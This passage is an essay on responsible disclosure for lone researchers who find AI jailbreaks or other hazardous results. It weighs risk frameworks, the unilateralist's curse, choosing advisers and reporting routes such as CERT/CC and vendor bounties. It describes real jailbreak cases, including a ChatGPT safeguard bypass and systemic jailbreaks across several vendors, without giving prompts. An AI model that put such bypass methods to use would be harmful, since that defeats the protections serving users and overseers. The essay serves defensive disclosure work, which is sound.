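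The estimate is easier to make when broken into questions that one person can answer: who would gain a new ability, how soon others would find the same thing, whether anyone can fix the problem, how much harm one misuse could do, what defenders would learn, and whether a partial release would keep most of the benefit. Published frameworks help with each question, although most were written with whole fields or institutions in mind.

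### Who gains an ability they lacked

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the finding but not to discover it themselves. Ready-to-run code widens the zone to include people with little skill, and a rare insight widens it to include experts.

A researcher can list a few specific adversaries, such as a stalker, a fraud gang and an intelligence agency, and ask whether each could use the release and whether each could get the same thing elsewhere. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable adversary. A government may well be able to build its own version of a tool, but a release could still help the much larger number of people who can't.

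Attackers may also lack something other than information. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe how the consortium behind the AILuminate safety test decided what to publish about jailbreaks. One criterion was whether attackers are held back by a lack of information or of material resources. Critics of the drug-discovery article thought the obstacle to making chemical weapons was getting the materials and laboratory skill. Hackers are much more likely to lack information.

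Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations. The two for individual researchers are to report more about each piece of work, including its possible consequences, and to make it normal to discuss them. It advises researchers to concentrate on the "marginal capability increase" from their own contribution. For example, someone who makes face recognition slightly more accurate can cite existing work on surveillance and focus on what the extra accuracy makes possible.

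This keeps the analysis specific, but each small step in a long series could look harmless. The Partnership on AI acknowledges that a small improvement can push a harmful technology past a tipping point. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging the whole family of methods that a paper might lead to. Some people dismissed the risk of GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer, but later models were soon becoming easier to steer. The narrower test seems better for a finished prompt, which people will mostly use as it is, and the broader one for a method that others will build on.

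Bostrom's typology helps identify which part of a release creates the risk. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, so redacting them can remove most of the risk. Redaction helps much less with an idea hazard, where the general idea is enough to create the risk. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. An attacker has to search through countless ways to do harm, so a warning that singles out an effective one saves them work. A researcher worried about attention hazards should probably cut the publicity before the technical detail. Bostrom also describes evocation hazards, where a vivid presentation affects people in a way that a dry one wouldn't. I-XRAY's video is a plausible example.

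Attention hazards are the main reason to distrust the excuse that everything in a release was already public. The excuse is strongest when the people who might misuse the finding are known to be using it already. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* had evidence that businesses were already selling services for manipulating AI search, which supports the excuse much better than showing that somebody could have found the method in an old paper.

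### How soon others would find it

A researcher can roughly estimate what a release would add from how much time, money and skill the finding took. The Partnership on AI recommends reporting how much computing power a project used, partly because this shows what an attacker would need to match it. A jailbreak that one person assembled in an afternoon from published techniques has probably occurred to others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that AI systems able to generate knowledge quickly could make the spread of dangerous information irreversible. The same speed should also shorten the time before others rediscover a withheld finding.

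Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher should consider whether attackers would find something themselves, but not whether other researchers would publish it. Instead, the researcher should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise, five groups with the same finding could each publish because the other four might, and the prediction would come true only because they all believed it. For months, each group that had privately copied GPT-2 could have justified publishing in this way.

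This rule is hard to follow in every case. If a rival's paper reporting the same finding is coming out on Friday, withholding the finding after Friday protects almost nobody. A reasonable compromise is to ignore what other researchers might publish when deciding whether to publish, but to reconsider once one of them has published.

The *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) from USENIX, an association that runs a leading computer security conference, normally requires authors to tell those responsible as soon as they discover a flaw, because attackers may find it too. The conference may reject a paper if its authors waited without a convincing reason.

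### Whether anyone can fix it

The argument for publishing software flaws depends on publication leading to a repair. People have often applied its conclusion to AI without checking whether that condition holds. In an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, Aaron Gokaslan criticised OpenAI for delaying GPT-2 by several months, pointing out that delays for software flaws often last about one month. But OpenAI could not have patched GPT-2 in a month, because the worry was that readers would believe the text it generated.

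Shevlane and Dafoe give examples from fields where fixes are harder. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks all over the world by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The imbalance between helping attackers and helping defenders is greater in nuclear engineering, where a uranium centrifuge design helps someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

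Automatic detection may help less than it seems to when AI exploits something engineers can't patch, such as people's trust in a familiar voice. Grover's developers found that after their detector had filtered out the fake articles it recognised, the remaining fakes were harder to detect unless the detector was retrained on many new examples. To be useful, even an accurate detector of faked voices might have to monitor ordinary telephone calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

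Shevlane and Dafoe reached this view before chatbots were common, and it probably overstates the problem for jailbreaks of models that companies run themselves. Their criteria include whether someone can impose a fix centrally, which these companies can. A jailbreak for downloaded weights is much more like the master key. Calling both "AI research" hides this difference, so it is better to ask who could make the fix and whether it would reach everyone at risk.

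### How much harm one misuse could do

Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. They considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, whether the content had a lawful use, and how sophisticated the likely attackers were. For weapons capable of mass casualties, they published only results pooled across all eight models they tested, and they don't expect to publish anything more detailed.

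Maple and colleagues gave child sexual exploitation equal scrutiny because such content has no lawful purpose. However, child-safety experts told them that results for each model would help organisations that respond to abuse. The researchers now expect to publish those results, but only with margins of error, which they can't yet calculate properly. This is a sensible condition for a lone researcher too, because a wrong claim that one model is especially weak could mislead its users and unfairly damage its developer.

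Almost any general tool could contribute to some catastrophe, so judging by the worst case works only if most of these scenarios are excluded as unrealistic, and people will disagree about which to exclude. The test is most useful for noticing when an average would be misleading. If 999 people out of 1,000 would use a prompt for pranks and the other could use it to kill thousands, the typical user hardly matters. If the worst outcome is a few hours of annoying spam, an ordinary comparison of likely harms and benefits is good enough.

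### What defenders would learn

Researchers often justify publication by saying it helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the same tests to defenders as to attackers. They ask whether defenders would have known anyway, whether defenders can use the knowledge, and how many more people would start working on a solution. A large technology company may already know about a weakness in its product when its customers and regulators don't.

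*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* gives a good short example of this reasoning. It argues that manipulators can already buy the know-how, while defenders need measurements to decide which problems to tackle first. Each part of the argument names a group and what that group would gain, so a critic can dispute it with evidence.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents for hacking and found that 57 per cent recognised that their work was dual-use, but only 15 per cent reported specific countermeasures. Of the 31 papers that recognised the problem, 77 per cent reported none. These figures may understate how careful the authors were, since 43 per cent of the papers didn't release their code and didn't give security as the reason. Some of these authors may have held it back as a precaution.

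Researchers can also shift the balance toward defense. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest putting extra work into defensive tools and advice and releasing those more widely than the finding. The Harvard students' opt-out instructions are an example of such advice.

### What a partial release would keep

Navaie's four levels of disclosure are full publication, redaction, gated access and delay. With a delayed release, the researcher announces at once that the material exists and explains why it is restricted. The levels are meant to separate evidence from capability. Navaie compares this with the practice of drug companies, which publish trial plans and side effects but not how to make the drug.

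A researcher can ask which claim each part of a release supports. Maple and colleagues published their scoring rules, the measured error rates of their automatic judge and an overall grade for each model. They withheld the attack prompts, the code and the names of the techniques, but kept the full records for authorised auditors. Readers can therefore assess much of the method without being able to repeat the attacks. They still have to trust MLCommons about the attacks themselves, and an established consortium is easier to trust than an unknown individual.

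*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how models' safeguards weaken over a conversation, is closer to what a lone researcher could do. It named the general strategies that had worked, because other papers already described them, but withheld the exact prompts and offered them to researchers on request. The author didn't notify any of the three affected companies, on the grounds that the weakness wasn't new. That looks like a mistake, because emailing them would have added almost no risk. If the exact prompts would give attackers practical help, they would probably help the companies too, and some companies may not have blocked this version of the strategy, even if the general strategy is old.

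*Paper2Skill* (2026) presents software that turns published jailbreak research into reusable tests, so withholding code now protects less if the paper fully describes the method.

Conference rules can make partial release awkward. In the code of ethics in its *Main Track Handbook* (2026), NeurIPS asks authors to consider foreseeable misuse and to release high-risk models with safeguards. It also asks for enough information to reproduce every result. An author with a dangerous result may find it hard to do both. USENIX addresses the conflict more directly by normally requiring authors to share code and data when they submit, but letting them explain an omission, for instance if attackers could use the material before defences are in place. Someone posting on a blog could include a similar explanation.

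### An illustration of timing

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a chatbot. If they publish it, the company rushes out a fix in one month, and attackers can use the flaw until then. If they report it privately, the company is under less pressure and takes three months to fix it. Users are safe during that time unless somebody else finds the flaw.

| What the researcher does | Fix arrives | Others find the flaw | Months of exposure |
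|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | After 1 month | Immediately, from the publication | 1 |
| Reports privately | After 3 months | After 2 months | 1 |
| Reports privately | After 3 months | After 6 months | 0 |
| Reports privately | Never | After 2 months | No limit |

With a private report, exposure lasts from the time someone else rediscovers the flaw until it is fixed, or is zero if the fix comes first. A private report therefore leads to less exposure than publication whenever rediscovery takes more than two months. At exactly two months the exposure is equal, but a private report is probably still better, because publication reveals the flaw to everyone, while a rediscoverer may be one person who never misuses it. The main argument for publication is that it also lets users protect themselves, for example by switching to another chatbot.

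If the company never acts, reporting the flaw privately may be worse than publishing it, because attackers who find the flaw can keep using it. A deadline for publication limits how long they can do so. Suppose the researcher publishes after three months without a fix, and the publicity leads the company to repair the flaw a month later. If others found the flaw after two months, users are exposed for two months. If nobody else found it before the deadline, they are exposed for one month, the same as with immediate publication. A deadline only helps if publicity will get a company to act after it ignored a private report, so it helps to know how the company has responded to public criticism before.

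The table also treats the date of rediscovery as known. Suppose rediscovery is equally likely to happen immediately or after four months. The average is still two months, but exposure after a private report is now three months in the first case and none in the second, an average of one and a half. Early rediscovery adds more exposure than late rediscovery removes, because exposure can't fall below zero. A researcher who is very unsure about the date should therefore push harder for a quick fix and shouldn't treat the average as a safe period.

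### When nobody can fix it

Suppose the flaw is in a model that people have already downloaded. If the researcher publishes the flaw, exposure starts immediately, whereas if they withhold it and others find it six months later, exposure starts then. No fix will end the exposure in either case, so withholding only delays it.

The value of a delay depends on how long the flaw will matter. A six-month delay prevents half of the exposure if almost everyone will have moved to a different model within a year, but only 5 per cent if people will keep using the model for ten years. Even a short delay may be worthwhile if a single misuse could be catastrophic, or if defenders can use the time for something other than a patch. A bank, for example, can't stop people from faking voices, but it can use the time to start calling customers back before it moves their money.

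A publication deadline makes little sense when nobody can fix the problem, because its purpose is to press somebody into fixing it. An extreme case is a simple recipe for a new pandemic virus. Health authorities couldn't remove the danger in 90 days, and publishing on day 91 would only give the recipe to people who wanted to use it. The researcher should have no planned publication date for such a recipe, though they could still warn the authorities privately. USENIX tells authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish finished research, or not to do the research at all.

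### A short written procedure

Navaie would have a committee of at least three people, including an outside expert, complete and sign a form for every restriction. The form covers who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, what could reduce it, which level of disclosure applies, and when to look at the decision again. A lone researcher can't easily assemble such a committee, but can answer similar questions on one page:

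1. Stop. Don't improve the finding, post about it or run further tests until the page is finished, except for tests needed to answer a question on it.
2. Record the estimate. Write the date, a short answer to each of the questions about added risk, and the reasons. Give ranges for anything uncertain.
3. List the partial releases. Include a private report and a version without the operational details, and note what each would give attackers and defenders.
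4. Choose one and set a review date. A good date is shortly before the situation is likely to change, such as when the company expects to finish its fix.
5. State what would change the decision. Possible triggers are a confirmed fix, somebody else's publication, signs of misuse or a company's failure to reply.

For the invented chatbot flaw, the researcher might write on the page that they expect the company to fix it in two to four months and someone else to find it in three to twelve. They would report it privately, review the decision after ten weeks, and publish a redacted account after three months if the company hadn't acted. If they saw anyone else discussing the flaw, they would tell the company immediately.

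*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) may help someone who doesn't know how to begin the second step. Its method starts with identifying everyone the research could harm or help. USENIX includes the researchers among these people, since their work may expose them to disturbing material or legal trouble.

The page should describe the finding only vaguely, in case someone steals it. The Partnership on AI notes that a published discussion of possible misuse can become a "roadmap" for attackers. Navaie wants a public log of every restriction and who approved it, so that others can challenge the decision. A public log is reasonable for a jailbreak, but a private, dated record is safer for a withheld idea.

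### When the estimates are guesses

Nobody knows these numbers. There is no reliable data on how long jailbreaks take to rediscover, and a researcher can make almost any decision look sensible by adjusting the guesses. Writing the guesses down could also create what the Partnership on AI calls a "false sense of security", if people believe they have covered every risk but have missed a serious one.

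But the researcher has to decide anyway, and someone who publishes on instinct makes the same guesses without stating them. The guesses don't need to be precise. In the illustration, it only matters whether rediscovery will take more or less than two months, so someone who thinks it will take between three months and two years has a clear answer despite the wide range. If the range includes the point where the answer changes, the researcher can look for more evidence about that number or choose the option that is easier to reverse, which usually means withholding for now. Used repeatedly, that argument would justify keeping everything secret forever, so the researcher should have to give a current reason for continuing to withhold at each review.

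USENIX tells authors not to choose what they want to do and then find an ethical argument for it, so that they don't adjust their guesses to fit a decision. It asks them to state and justify their assumptions and to consider how an outsider would judge the project. It also doesn't accept an earlier paper as an excuse for doing the same thing, because circumstances change. These are good rules, but researchers may find them hard to enforce on themselves. Following them is easier if researchers complete the estimate before drafting the paper or the announcement, when they have less invested in publishing.

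Researchers also tend to overrate their own findings. Leahy thought his weak model matched GPT-2, and people told Beren Millidge about dangerous secrets that had been in the literature for years. Someone working alone can best correct for this by comparing the finding with what is already public. For example, someone with a new jailbreak can try it and a published one on the same few mild requests and see how much better the new one does. OpenAI made a similar comparison between the full GPT-2 and the version it had already released, and Anthropic checked whether weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results. If the difference is small, the added risk is probably small too.

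A researcher who overrates a finding may withhold it because they exaggerate its danger, or publish it because they exaggerate how much defenders need it. Withholding a finding that turns out to be weak usually deprives the public of only a weak finding, whereas publishing a dangerous one can't be undone. This favours caution when a single misuse could be very serious, though not in every case, because even a weak result can save other people from wasting months on the same idea.

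The Partnership on AI's advice could also push researchers in the opposite direction. The Partnership expects people who make larger contributions to discuss consequences more, and it acknowledges that this gives them a reason to play their contributions down. Somebody who wants to publish without much trouble can describe the work as a minor improvement on known methods, and may come to believe it. Comparing the work with public alternatives also helps here, but the same person still chooses the test and interprets the result, so there is good reason to ask somebody else before deciding.

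## Asking other people before deciding

When several people can each release something, whoever thinks most highly of releasing it decides for all of them. By August 2019 more than five groups had copied GPT-2 and kept their copies private, but two students disagreed and made a full-size copy public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Even if everyone wants what is best for the public and estimates the value of a release honestly and carefully, harmful releases will still be too common, because it takes only one person whose estimate is too high.

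The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth, so winners tend to overpay.

### The curse in numbers

In the paper's model, releasing a finding has a true value to the public, which is negative if the release does more harm than good. Nobody knows this value. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person releases the finding if their estimate is above zero.

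Suppose the true value is −1. A person releases only if their error is greater than +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that five people all hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42 per cent, so at least one releases 58 per cent of the time.

| Who decides | Harmful finding released (true value −1) | Beneficial finding released (true value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 16% | 84% |
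| Any one of five | 58% | Over 99% |
| Any one of ten | 82% | Over 99% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | Under 1% | 42% |

Giving everyone a veto causes the opposite mistake. If all five have to agree to a release, they block a beneficial one 58 per cent of the time. Conjecture's rule that one project member could keep a secret indefinitely has the same weakness. A majority vote does well at avoiding both mistakes.

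A lone researcher can get some of this benefit by asking two advisers and following the majority of the three, which cuts the chance of releasing a harmful finding from 16 to 7 per cent. But if five people have the same finding and each asks two advisers of their own, there is still a 30 per cent chance that at least one of them releases it. If they all ask the same two advisers, the chance falls to 18 per cent. An adviser is therefore more useful when everyone who has the finding knows to consult them.

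### Advisers who think alike

These figures assume that people's errors are unrelated. If five advisers all got their opinion from the same respected blogger, a majority vote counts one opinion five times, and a harmful release goes ahead 16 per cent of the time, the same rate as if one person had decided. Even if only half of the variance in each adviser's error comes from a shared source, the majority approves a harmful release about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when errors are unrelated.

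A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, imagines a population where 90 per cent follow one guru. Whatever the guru believes looks like the consensus, and the other 10 per cent look like mavericks even if they independently reached the same conclusion as one another. Agreement between two people who normally disagree is often better evidence than agreement among ten who read the same forum.

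### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation should become less likely to act alone, and describe three ways to do it.

One option is to share information and reasoning until people agree. But a researcher may not know who else has the finding, and whether to share the information may be what is in dispute. People also often still disagree after a full discussion.

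Each person can also lower their own estimate. Sensible bidders at an auction do this by asking what the item is probably worth if everyone else has bid less. A researcher can ask, "If I'm the only one who would release this, what have the others noticed that I haven't?" Under the paper's assumptions, four people do best if each releases only when their estimate is above 1. If the true value is −1, this rule cuts the chance that any of them releases from 50 to 9 per cent. If the true value is +1, at least one still releases 94 per cent of the time.

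People don't seem to make this adjustment well. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. Participants usually acted alone too often. Reluctance to take sole blame for a bad outcome discouraged them from doing so, which reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

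In one of the experiments, each player got a private clue about whether a box held a prize, and any player could then make the whole group open it. In *Unilateralist*, Baldava built a simulation based on the results. In a group of three, the simulated players act when they are about 76 per cent sure on average, close to the best threshold of 75. In a group of 50, they act when they are about 77 per cent sure, but should wait until they are 97 per cent sure. If researchers behave in the same way, their caution falls furthest short of what is needed when many other people could also release the finding.

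The adjustment is also harder than it looks, because if everyone holds back when the others are silent, the silence no longer shows what anybody thinks. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points this out and gives a mathematical solution for perfectly rational people who can't communicate, in which those who favour publication publish only some of the time, at random. In its example, 15 people are each right 75 per cent of the time, and each person in favour publishes with a probability of about 15 per cent. By the post's formulas, somebody then publishes a harmful paper about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if everyone follows their first impression and 2 per cent under a majority vote.

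The remaining remedy is for researchers to keep their own opinion but let others decide. They can follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or publish only if they think a majority would approve. American microbiologists did a version of this in 1974, when they paused some genetic research until they agreed on safety guidelines at a conference the following year. A lone researcher can imagine how others would vote without revealing the finding, but people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

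Deferring to custom only works if a suitable custom exists. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, found that 59 per cent of machine-learning researchers agreed that research institutions should discuss the ethics of publication beforehand. Even if every institution adopted this practice, it wouldn't cover independent researchers.

### The case for acting alone

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that he would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among those people, and that much historical progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. They reply that people may remember successful defiance better than failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have favoured the leak.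 They also suggest that people in the past may have been too obedient, so that the unilateralist's curse, which leads to too much independent action, partly made up for this.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that people are still too obedient. Those who don't conform lose funding, promotions and sometimes their freedom, so a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. The post recommends that people who oppose an action name the specific harm instead of appealing to such a principle.

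Naming the harm is good advice, but the rest of the argument doesn't apply well to independent AI researchers. Ellsberg risked prison, whereas a jailbreaker who publishes often gains followers and job offers. Ellsberg's colleagues also had selfish reasons to stay silent, so their silence was weak evidence that leaking was wrong. The silence of AI company employees who have signed non-disclosure agreements is weak evidence for the same reason. If the other people who know about a finding are independent and have kept quiet, their silence is stronger evidence that publishing would be wrong.

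The curse also matters less when somebody else can catch the mistake. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes a chemist whose software finds a promising malaria drug but warns of possible side effects. The chemist should almost certainly pass the drug on, because later stages of testing exist to find such problems. A jailbreak posted on X goes through no later testing. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and said that future AI fell into all three categories.

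### Whom to ask

Armstrong also criticises researchers who altered flu viruses for relying on reviewers with much the same priorities as their own. Asking three people with different outlooks is an easy way to avoid this.

- A subject expert can say whether the finding is real and how much it would help someone. For a prompt that gets answers about chemical weapons, this means a chemist, because a jailbreaker can't tell whether the answers are right.
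- A security specialist can say who could fix the problem, how long this usually takes, and how to report it.
- Someone inclined to publish can say what defenders and other researchers would lose from silence. Without this person, the group may turn into a collection of vetoes.

A jailbreaker can most easily ask other jailbreakers, but their opinions are likely to be skewed. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among people capable of an action leaves out anyone who thought it was a bad idea and therefore never learned how to do it. Many people who think publishing jailbreaks is wrong have presumably never tried to find one.

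*Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* says that senior biosecurity professionals have different thresholds for what counts as an infohazard. Some of the experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* want threats discussed more openly, while others put more weight on discretion. A researcher who wants permission can therefore keep asking until somebody gives it. This recreates the curse, because the chance that at least one of five advisers approves a harmful release is again 58 per cent. The researcher can prevent this by choosing all the advisers before asking any of them and counting every answer.

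### How to combine their answers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of AI models, provides the best recent evidence on how well AI safety researchers agree. Ten researchers scored 135 research proposals, first alone and then again after discussing them in pairs. Before discussion, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, about as often as by chance.

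Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement across all the judgments was 49 per cent afterwards. But agreement rose from 59 to 68 per cent for judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about. These judgments were about the quality of research, not its danger, and the 68 per cent figure comes from only 65 comparisons. Still, the result is a good reason to ask advisers how sure they are, and to give little weight to opinions they aren't confident in.

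In the recorded discussions, one researcher had misread the proposal in 17 per cent of the disagreements and didn't know about earlier work in 9 per cent. An adviser can correct such mistakes quickly. Another 44 per cent came from different expectations about how AI would behave or different views of what mattered, which are much harder to settle. When advisers still disagree after clearing up the facts, the researcher should probably follow the majority instead of trying to persuade everyone.

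Advisers should give their first answers separately, so that the most senior person doesn't set everyone else's opinion. The researcher can then share the reasons, let people revise, and record:

- who gave advice, when, and what they knew about the finding
- each person's first answer, final answer and confidence
- their main reason, and what would change their mind
- who employs or funds them
- what the researcher did, and why, if it went against the advice.

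The record doesn't need to contain the finding, and advisers should know that it exists.

### Asking without spreading the hazard

Every adviser who learns how to reproduce a finding is another person who could release it. Leahy could ask publicly for counterarguments because GPT-2 was already widely known, but someone with an unpublished jailbreak can't ask that openly.

To limit the risk of consulting others, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, ask people to leave hazardous details out of the first message and arrange a more secure conversation if the adviser needs them. In the first message, the sender could say only that they have found a way past several companies' safeguards, haven't told anyone, and want advice on whether to publish.

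*How to navigate potential infohazards* makes the worse suggestion of asking vague questions on a public forum and gradually making them more specific unless an expert objects. Experts may not see the question, or may stay silent because objecting would draw attention to it. By the time someone objects, the earlier questions may have revealed most of the idea.

Holding back details makes the advice worse, so each adviser should get as much detail as their role requires. The subject expert may need to see real outputs. The security specialist mostly needs to know which systems are affected and how reliably the technique works. The adviser inclined to publish usually needs only a description of the finding and of what a redacted version would contain. An access list like Conjecture's helps the researcher track who knows what.

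### Advisers with something to gain

An employee of the affected company may know whether a jailbreak is new, how serious it is and how quickly the company could block it. But the company benefits if the finding stays secret or sounds minor, and this may influence the employee's advice without the employee noticing. The employee may also have to tell the company, in which case asking for advice amounts to reporting the finding. Reporting is often a good thing to do, but the researcher should do it deliberately.

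The safest approach is to ask the employee about facts, such as how long a fix would take, and to ask somebody else whether to publish. If the researcher does ask the employee about publishing, the answer shouldn't settle a decision that is otherwise evenly balanced.

Outsiders have interests too. A rival company's employee may gain if the finding embarrasses the affected company, and a consultant may hope to work for that company. Bakerlee and Alexanian mention that Alexanian doesn't award grants in the field, although Bakerlee's colleagues do. This is useful to know because someone who hopes for funding might hesitate to tell a funder about a possible mistake.

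### Services an outsider can use

Some named biosecurity advisers will talk to strangers. Bakerlee, for example, offers to discuss concerns with people who contact him through an online form, anonymously if they wish. The guidance was written for students on a course, but its list of topics that are generally safe to discuss could help other people too. The list includes the 2021 drug-discovery experiment, with a warning that information about language models inventing new biological weapons could be hazardous.

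In *How to disclose a new x risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one specialist expected that biosecurity advisers would rather hear a mistaken worry than see a serious hazard spread because someone was too nervous to ask. Another participant thought that even busy experts would pass a message on to a suitable junior colleague. These comments are encouraging, but there seems to be no public record of how many people have used such advisers or whether the advice prevented any harm. Confidential advice is hard to evaluate because its successes are usually invisible. Biosecurity advisers are a natural choice for an AI finding about pathogens, but not for one about hacking or face recognition.

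Amateur biologists once had a more formal service. According to DIYbio's *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, a free panel of volunteer safety professionals began answering questions from the public in January 2013. People sent in questions online, with contact details optional, and some panel members wrote answers to selected ones for publication, according to DIYbio's *How It Works*. The panel has since closed, and DIYbio invites funders interested in a similar programme to get in touch. DIYbio says that context mattered a lot, but the experts often knew too little about the questioner's workspace. A panel for AI findings would have the same difficulty, and it couldn't publish most of its answers. It would also need funding that doesn't depend on one temporary grant.

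University ethics boards are of limited help because they mainly protect study participants. Under US federal rules, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board could properly approve a project with no human participants, or decide it had nothing to review, even if publishing the result would be dangerous. Individual university staff may be more helpful. DIYbio suggests looking for "a sympathetic biosafety professional" at a local university, and a researcher with a jailbreak could similarly write to a computer security professor.

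### AI models as advisers

An AI model is available at any hour and costs very little, but there isn't much evidence that its judgement is good enough. TASTE asks models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Baig and colleagues estimated that human experts would get 77 per cent of its 92 pairs right. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60 per cent, and the others did about as well as chance.

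The test may understate what models and people can do. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, while the models read and wrote little text and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 improved from 48 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting to 60 per cent at the highest.

More importantly, TASTE doesn't measure whether a model can judge the danger of releasing something. Another model wrote the proposals, which described research nobody had done yet, and the test treated a confident researcher's preference as the right answer. A model's score may therefore not predict whether it gives good advice about releasing a jailbreak. Researchers could build a more relevant test from release decisions whose results are now known, though the famous ones may be in models' training data.

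Two of the weaknesses TASTE found would probably matter for release advice too. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even when told not to focus on this. Someone who asks "Is it safe to publish this?" may therefore get a different answer from someone who asks "Should I withhold this?" Asking both questions in separate conversations is an easy check. If the answers conflict, the model's opinion should count for very little.

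Copies of one model share their training and probably most of their mistakes, so asking five copies is also not the same as asking five advisers. Models from different companies may share many mistakes too.

A model is more useful for finding things the researcher missed, such as an earlier paper or a group the release could harm, because the researcher can check these without trusting the model's judgement. A general description is usually enough for this, so the researcher can avoid giving the full finding to the company that runs the model.

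## Where a lone researcher can report a finding

In November 2024 Dave Kuszmar, a freelance security researcher, came across a way past ChatGPT's safeguards while studying how the model makes decisions, but he had great trouble reporting it. heise online's *ChatGPT*, drawing on his interview with the news site BleepingComputer, lists the contacts he tried. OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, a platform that collects reports of software flaws for companies. The FBI and other US authorities showed no interest. He tried OpenAI again together with BleepingComputer, without success, and then went to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which finally got through.

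Sending him to Bugcrowd was unlikely to help. OpenAI runs its bounty programme there, and SC Media reported that the programme excluded jailbreaks when it opened in April 2023.

CERT/CC, which belongs to Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports of software flaws to the companies responsible since 1988. It told OpenAI about Kuszmar's jailbreak on 16 December, reproduced it, and published a note 45 days later, on 30 January (CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025)). By then OpenAI had made changes, and a spokesperson thanked Kuszmar for the report. heise online reports that the jailbreak still worked afterwards with a few small adjustments. Through CERT/CC, Kuszmar got a reply and a partial repair, after failing to get any reply on his own.

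His next report was harder to handle because the jailbreak worked on eight companies' services. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers this jailbreak and a similar one reported by Jacob Liddle. CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April. The first five companies had 50 days to respond, but X had only 17. Microsoft's Copilot was also affected, but CERT/CC doesn't list Microsoft among the companies it notified.

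CERT/CC wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services. The only statement it printed came from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's design. Readers can't tell which of the other companies fixed anything. A coordinator can make sure companies hear about a problem, but CERT/CC couldn't make them answer in public.

CERT/CC also outlined the techniques in both notes. It called the two jailbreaks in the second note low in severity on their own, but it gave the one in the first note no such rating and warned that criminals could exploit it on a large scale. A researcher who thinks that even an outline would be dangerous should agree on the wording with CERT/CC before handing anything over.

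Kuszmar later described several exploits that worked on nearly all the major language models in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He called for companies to slow deployment and be more open, and for large-scale safety research before people integrate these systems further into society. In July 2026, CERT/CC reissued its record of his first report and listed the article as a reference. For someone without an employer, a dated public record like this is valuable evidence of who found the flaw.

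### The routes in late 2026

A researcher in Kuszmar's position now has more places to report a finding. Their terms differ so much that they are worth reading before sending anything.

| Route | Who may use it | Who grades the report | Whether the researcher may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons bounties | Applicants the company accepts, after signing a confidentiality agreement | The company, by rules it doesn't publish | Only with the company's consent |
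| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | Anthropic, which has published a draft scale | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
| Anthropic's email address for other jailbreaks | Anyone | Anthropic | No clear terms for jailbreaks |
| Google's feedback buttons and SpaceXAI's safety address | Anyone | The company, if anyone does | No agreement to sign |
| CERT/CC | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | CERT/CC decides whether to take it further | Yes, and CERT/CC may publish its own note |
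| FLARE-AI, a reporting tool | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Whoever receives the report | Depends on the recipient |

The confidentiality agreement for OpenAI's weapons bounty covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Some bounty programmes run for only a month or two and are limited to one product or one kind of attack. In 2025, for example, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of filters it hadn't yet released.

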